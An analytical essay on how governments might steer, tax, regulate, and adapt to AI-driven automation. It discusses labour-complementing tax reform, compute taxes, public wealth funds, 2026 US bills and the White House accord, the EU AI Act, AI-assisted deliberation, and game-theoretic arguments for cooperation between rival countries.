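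Britain took 62 years to go from Arkwright's mill to an effective factory law. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a government would have to respond in about six years to be equally prompt. British workers also won their reforms while factories needed their labour, which gave them bargaining power that people might lose if AI could do their jobs.

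## Methods of steering and their limits

Parliament's factory laws limited working hours and kept young children out of the mills, but left inventors and mill owners to decide which machines to build. Governments now have more ways to intervene. They can influence which AI tools companies develop, who receives the profits and how fast developers train stronger models, and they can help everyone else cope with the results.

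### Favouring tools that raise demand for workers

In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask which innovations a government should encourage if it cares about workers. A government that could compensate the losers at no cost would favour whatever raised output most. But taxes and benefits are costly, so it may do better to accept slightly less output in return for technology that raises poorer people's wages. How much an innovation helps depends on how well it complements labour, how poor the affected workers are, and how much labour goes into the product.

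A tool that helps workers does not always raise demand for them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support agents by about 15 per cent, and that of the least experienced by about a third. If each agent handles 15 per cent more questions and customers ask no more than before, a firm needs about 13 per cent fewer agents. It needs more agents only if cheaper support leads customers to ask over 15 per cent more questions.

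Tax is the most direct way to change what firms build and buy. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, but software and equipment at only about 5 per cent. Suppose a clinic can pay a clerk $100 a day to manage its appointments or buy software that does it for $115 a day. If tax adds 30 per cent to the cost of the clerk and 5 per cent to the cost of the software, the clerk costs $130 and the software about $121. The clinic will choose the software, although the clerk uses fewer of society's resources. With equal tax rates, it would choose the clerk.

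In 2023, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson recommended taxing labour and capital at equal rates. They also recommended public funding for research on tools that complement workers, limits on workplace surveillance, and experts in government who could advise on which AI to buy for schools and hospitals. Public buyers have influence in education and healthcare because they pay for so much of the work.

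The likely gains from tax reform are modest. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best mix of taxes would raise American employment by 4 per cent and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. Taxing labour and software at equal rates saves the clerk's job when the software costs $115, but not when it costs $10.

Clean energy is the most encouraging precedent for steering technology. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2016 that carmakers facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. AI is harder to steer this way because nobody can measure how much labour a technology will replace, whereas governments can measure carbon. A general-purpose model that drafts a lawyer's letters today may handle the whole case next year, without anyone having chosen to build a different product.

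Korinek and Stiglitz argue that as machines make labour less valuable, steering technology towards workers becomes more worthwhile at first, but less so beyond a certain point, when governments should rely more on redistribution. In Restrepo's model, where compute can do all work, most income eventually goes to the owners of compute, regardless of which tools were developed first. Steering is therefore mainly a policy for the transition to such an economy.

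### Building protective technologies first

Governments and funders can also influence the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 and called it *differential technological development*. In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished three kinds of technology worth speeding up: those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it with something less dangerous.

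Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of a working missile shield, which would have very different effects depending on whether countries built it before or after many of them had intercontinental missiles. Timing also matters in software security today. According to Genewein and colleagues, the AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux also confirmed them and drafted repairs. If the people who maintain Linux get such a system a few months before criminals do, they can fix many of the flaws in time.

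This suggests a division of labour:

1. Researchers identify a capability that is likely to do harm and a defence against it.
2. Governments and charities pay for the defence, which often earns too little for private investors.
3. Developers give defenders early access to the relevant models.
4. If the defence is still not ready, governments try to delay the dangerous capability.

The last step is much harder than the others. One country can pay for a defence by itself, but delaying a profitable or militarily useful technology requires its rivals to delay it too, as in the adoption game.

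It can also be impossible to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who doubted that anyone could sort useful techniques from harmful ones, or "the lions from the lambs". Nielsen adds that some dangers may have no defence, so the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them. That would require people to recognise the danger before doing the research.

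The approach works better against attacks than against structural effects. A bank can buy software that blocks hackers, but no product protects a town from losing its entry-level jobs. The approach can still help when AI makes a filter useless. For example, employers would have been better off if they had adopted a reliable test of applicants' skills before AI made cover letters uninformative.

### Taxing and sharing the returns

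With redistribution, companies automate as they like and the government changes who gets the money, so no one has to predict which inventions will help workers.

Choosing what to tax is difficult. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood point out that modern governments rely mainly on taxing work and consumption. If AI replaces workers, consumption taxes could provide most of the revenue, because people would still spend income from capital. If AI systems later use most of the economy's output to build more AI, human consumption would also become too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems themselves. Taxing those systems heavily at an early stage would raise money immediately but leave less to tax later.

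A tax on compute looks simple to administer, since large data centres are hard to hide and already meter their electricity. But it would tax compute used for medical research as heavily as compute used to replace clerks. It would also raise less for the same work as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a compute tax of $10,000 on replacing a bookkeeper this year would fall to about $120 in four years. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax per automated task would not shrink like this, but an inspector would have to decide what counts as a task and whether a person would otherwise have done it.

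A government can own assets itself instead of taxing their owners. The Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976, receives at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals and invests them around the world. It holds roughly $80 billion, or about $108,000 per resident, and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though it increased part-time work.

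Alaska's experience also shows how insecure such payments are. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that politicians may set the dividend in the annual budget. Each resident received $3,284 in 2022 but only $1,000 in 2025. The state constitution bars politicians from spending the fund's principal but gives residents no claim to the dividend. A country that wanted people to live off such a fund would need to protect the payments too.

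Replacing wages with income from a public investment fund would take a far larger fund than Alaska's. At a 5 per cent withdrawal a year, Alaska's fund can provide about $5,400 per resident, most of which now pays for public services. At that rate, paying every American $20,000 a year would take about $400,000 per person, or roughly four-fifths of everything American households now own. Such a fund could replace wages only after AI had made the country much richer, but the government would have to start buying shares well before then. If it waited until wages had fallen, it would have to buy the shares at high prices or take them from their owners.

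A basic income could start sooner because taxes can pay for it directly. In a trial by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that the larger payment led people to work about 1.3 fewer hours a week. That is a drawback today, but it would matter much less in an economy where machines did most of the work. The trial cannot show whether voters would keep paying people whose work nobody needed, or whether those people would have any influence if the payments stopped.

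### American proposals to control the pace

The methods discussed so far treat the speed of AI development as fixed. Several American proposals from late 2026 would give the government some control over that speed, though their main purpose is safety.

The arrangement that applies now is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

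1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it independently.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Two weeks before the signing, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued in a letter to the Senate that voluntary measures go only as far as the companies allow.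 The accord is open to that objection, but it started within months, which no law could have done.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main AI bills before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others.

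The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit what goes into building a model. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

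A regulator would find it difficult to limit either capabilities or compute. A limit on capabilities requires an agreed way to measure them. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method, so a company could comply by one measure and break the rule by another. Compute is easier to count, but even if training compute were frozen, better algorithms would still raise effective compute about threefold a year. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit to hold progress steady.

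Slowing AI development would not stop existing models from spreading. People still use AI for only a small part of the work it could help with, so offices and schools would keep changing for years even if all training stopped. A slowdown would mostly give people more time before the next, larger changes.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would rise about 32-fold over those 18 months. The bill is also far from becoming law, as its sponsors released only an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer, none had reached the House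 floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The companies are also trying to shape the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The leak gave critics a chance to respond, which they do not get when lobbying stays private.

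### Laws already in force

California's binding law on advanced AI models took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish safety frameworks, update them every year and report on each new model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A slow fall in hiring would not meet that definition, however many people it affected.

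The European Union's AI Act covers more of ordinary life. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The European Commission has also been able since that date to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Act also lists eight areas of "high-risk" use, including hiring, education and access to credit. Systems in these areas will need risk management, sound data and human oversight.

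The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed those last duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the same amendments widened the restrictions on sexual deepfakes. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has postponed these requirements instead of fixing them. A supporter of the Act would object that the delay deprives people of 16 months of protection. Either way, the EU has shown that it can still revise its rules, which should somewhat reassure anyone who fears that early regulation will become permanent.

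| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Safety, and fair treatment in areas such as hiring and education |
| California's law | In force | Catastrophic accidents and misuse |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Safety of advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Safety, including the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Safety before release |
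| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Safety and outside evaluation |

Of the six measures, only the EU's AI Act deals directly with social effects, and it assesses one system at a time. An inspector can check whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly and whether a person can overrule it. But every program could pass these checks while employers overall hired far fewer beginners. None of the six would limit the total amount of automation or share out its profits.

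### Adapting to AI that spreads anyway

Laws aimed at a few large developers work less well once many others can build the same systems. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and co-authors therefore recommend that society also reduce the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of use. They distinguish interventions that make a harmful use less likely from those that keep the use from causing harm and those that limit the damage afterwards.

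Bernardi and co-authors describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, choose and carry out a response, then see how well it worked. To respond to election manipulation, one of their examples, a country can make it illegal to impersonate officials with AI, teach voters to check where a message came from, and allow a new vote if deception has affected the result. Governments can speed up the cycle by requiring companies to report incidents and by paying researchers to look for new problems.

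By watching what the richest users can do with AI, society can see what everyone will soon be able to do, and the rate at which prices fall gives a rough idea of how soon. If a capability costs $1 million to use when it first appears, only governments and large firms will use it. At the rate Genewein and colleagues give, a fall of at least fourfold a year, it will cost less than $1,000 after five years. Prices have recently fallen faster. One of their sources measured a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of reaching fixed benchmark scores, and at that rate the same drop takes less than three years.

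Adaptation suits problems that a particular institution can see and respond to. For example, STOC could change its submission rules and will soon see how well they work. Nobody can do the same for the labour market as a whole. People who lose their bargaining power also cannot regain it by adapting, because they have less to offer in exchange for help.

### Using AI to make decisions together

Adapting also requires people to agree on a response, and AI may be able to help them do so. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age:

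1. Each person writes down an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks a winner by simulating an election.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts new ones in response.
5. The members choose the final version.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and independent judges also rated them clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to minority criticisms instead of just restating the majority view. A virtual citizens' assembly with participants chosen to represent the British population produced similar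 results.

The human mediators were other participants, so the trial does not show that the machine outperforms professional mediators. The machine's larger advantage is that it could mediate for thousands of groups at once. But the participants had nothing at stake, whereas handloom weavers and mill owners did. The weavers and owners understood each other's positions fairly well, and a good joint statement would not have changed who profited from the looms.

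In 2015 Taiwan's government consulted the public about Uber using Polis, a simpler program that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements. Polis highlighted proposals with support across the groups, such as insurance and licences for drivers, and the government later put several of them into its rules. This worked because ministers had agreed to take the results seriously. A government can learn what its people want from this kind of consultation, but it remains free to ignore the results.

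Whoever runs the system influences the result by choosing the questions and the model that drafts the statements. Bias would be easier to detect if several organisations ran the same consultation with different models. Their results would still differ somewhat without bias, since people may sincerely accept more than one compromise.

### Cooperation between rival countries

A country that taxes capital, limits AI training or protects jobs may fear losing ground to one that doesn't. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says he thinks AI could weaken this fear by making the gains from cooperation enormous. If the economy could grow a thousandfold, he argues, two rivals that now compete for shares of a fixed total would have much more to gain from reaching that future safely than from taking 90 per cent of it instead of 50.

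The argument assumes that extra wealth matters less the more a country already has. Drexler represents this with logarithmic utility, where each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Moving from a 50 to a 90 per cent share is then worth ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = ln 1.8, or 0.59, whatever the total. A thousandfold expansion of the total is worth ln 1,000, or 6.9. Abundance therefore does not make the larger share less valuable, but only increases what a country might lose by fighting for it.

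Suppose a country can cooperate and receive half of the expanded economy, or try to dominate and receive 90 per cent. If the attempt fails, the expansion never happens and the country is left with half of today's total. With logarithmic utility, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds

ln *G* ÷ (ln *G* + ln 1.8)

where *G* is how many times larger the economy would become:

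| Size of the expansion | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 54% |
| 10-fold | 80% |
| 100-fold | 89% |
| 1,000-fold | 92% |

No government could be 92 per cent sure of winning, because it knows too little about its rival's secret projects and algorithms change too quickly. Drexler thinks this uncertainty is permanent and gives governments another reason to cooperate.

The result depends on what a country loses if its bid fails. If the loser of the race still gets 10 per cent of the economy, a bid is worthwhile only with at least a 73 per cent chance of success, whether or not the economy grows. Drexler's argument therefore works only if leaders believe that a failed bid would destroy the expansion, for example through a war. Leaders who think the losing side would just be a poorer part of a rich world have no new reason for restraint.

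Drexler's argument also depends on how leaders value wealth. A leader who cares equally about every additional unit of resources, perhaps because they bring power, needs only a 56 per cent chance of success to justify a bid for dominance in the thousandfold case. Drexler limits the claim to a single large move, but few countries compete that way. They take small steps, such as building another data centre. With logarithmic utility, a leader would accept a 0.3 per cent risk of losing the thousandfold expansion to raise the country's share from 50 to 51 per cent. No adviser could measure a risk that small, so leaders may treat it as zero and keep taking such steps.

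He also accepts that abundance does not solve the problem of security. A rival with vast resources could use them to attack, and a country might want the larger share for that reason alone. For this he proposes *structured transparency*, which means revealing specific facts to a rival without giving away everything else. Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of training runs:

1. Each keeps records of what its large data centres do, in a system that both have inspected.
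2. The rival may ask only questions agreed in advance, such as whether any run exceeded the limit.
3. Software removes other details from the answer, and restricts how often and when the rival may ask.
4. Both countries must give permission before anyone sees more.

If answers were quick and reliable, the countries would gain less from cheating, as would the two banks that inspect each other's lending. But the records cover only the data centres that the countries have declared. Finding hidden ones would take intelligence agencies or inspectors, and better algorithms would make smaller, easily hidden sites more useful every year. Structured transparency is also better at verifying large training runs than at verifying how soldiers use a finished model.

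Drexler does not expect governments to adopt these ideas soon. He suggests that analysts work out the details now, so that leaders have a plan ready if a crisis changes their minds. Meanwhile, international meetings on AI have moved from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Countries have found it somewhat easier to cooperate on tax, which matters more for most structural effects than a limit on training runs would. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies, to stop countries from attracting these companies with very low taxes. In January 2026, after pressure from the United States, they agreed to exempt American multinationals, which include most of the leading AI developers, from the tax's main rules.
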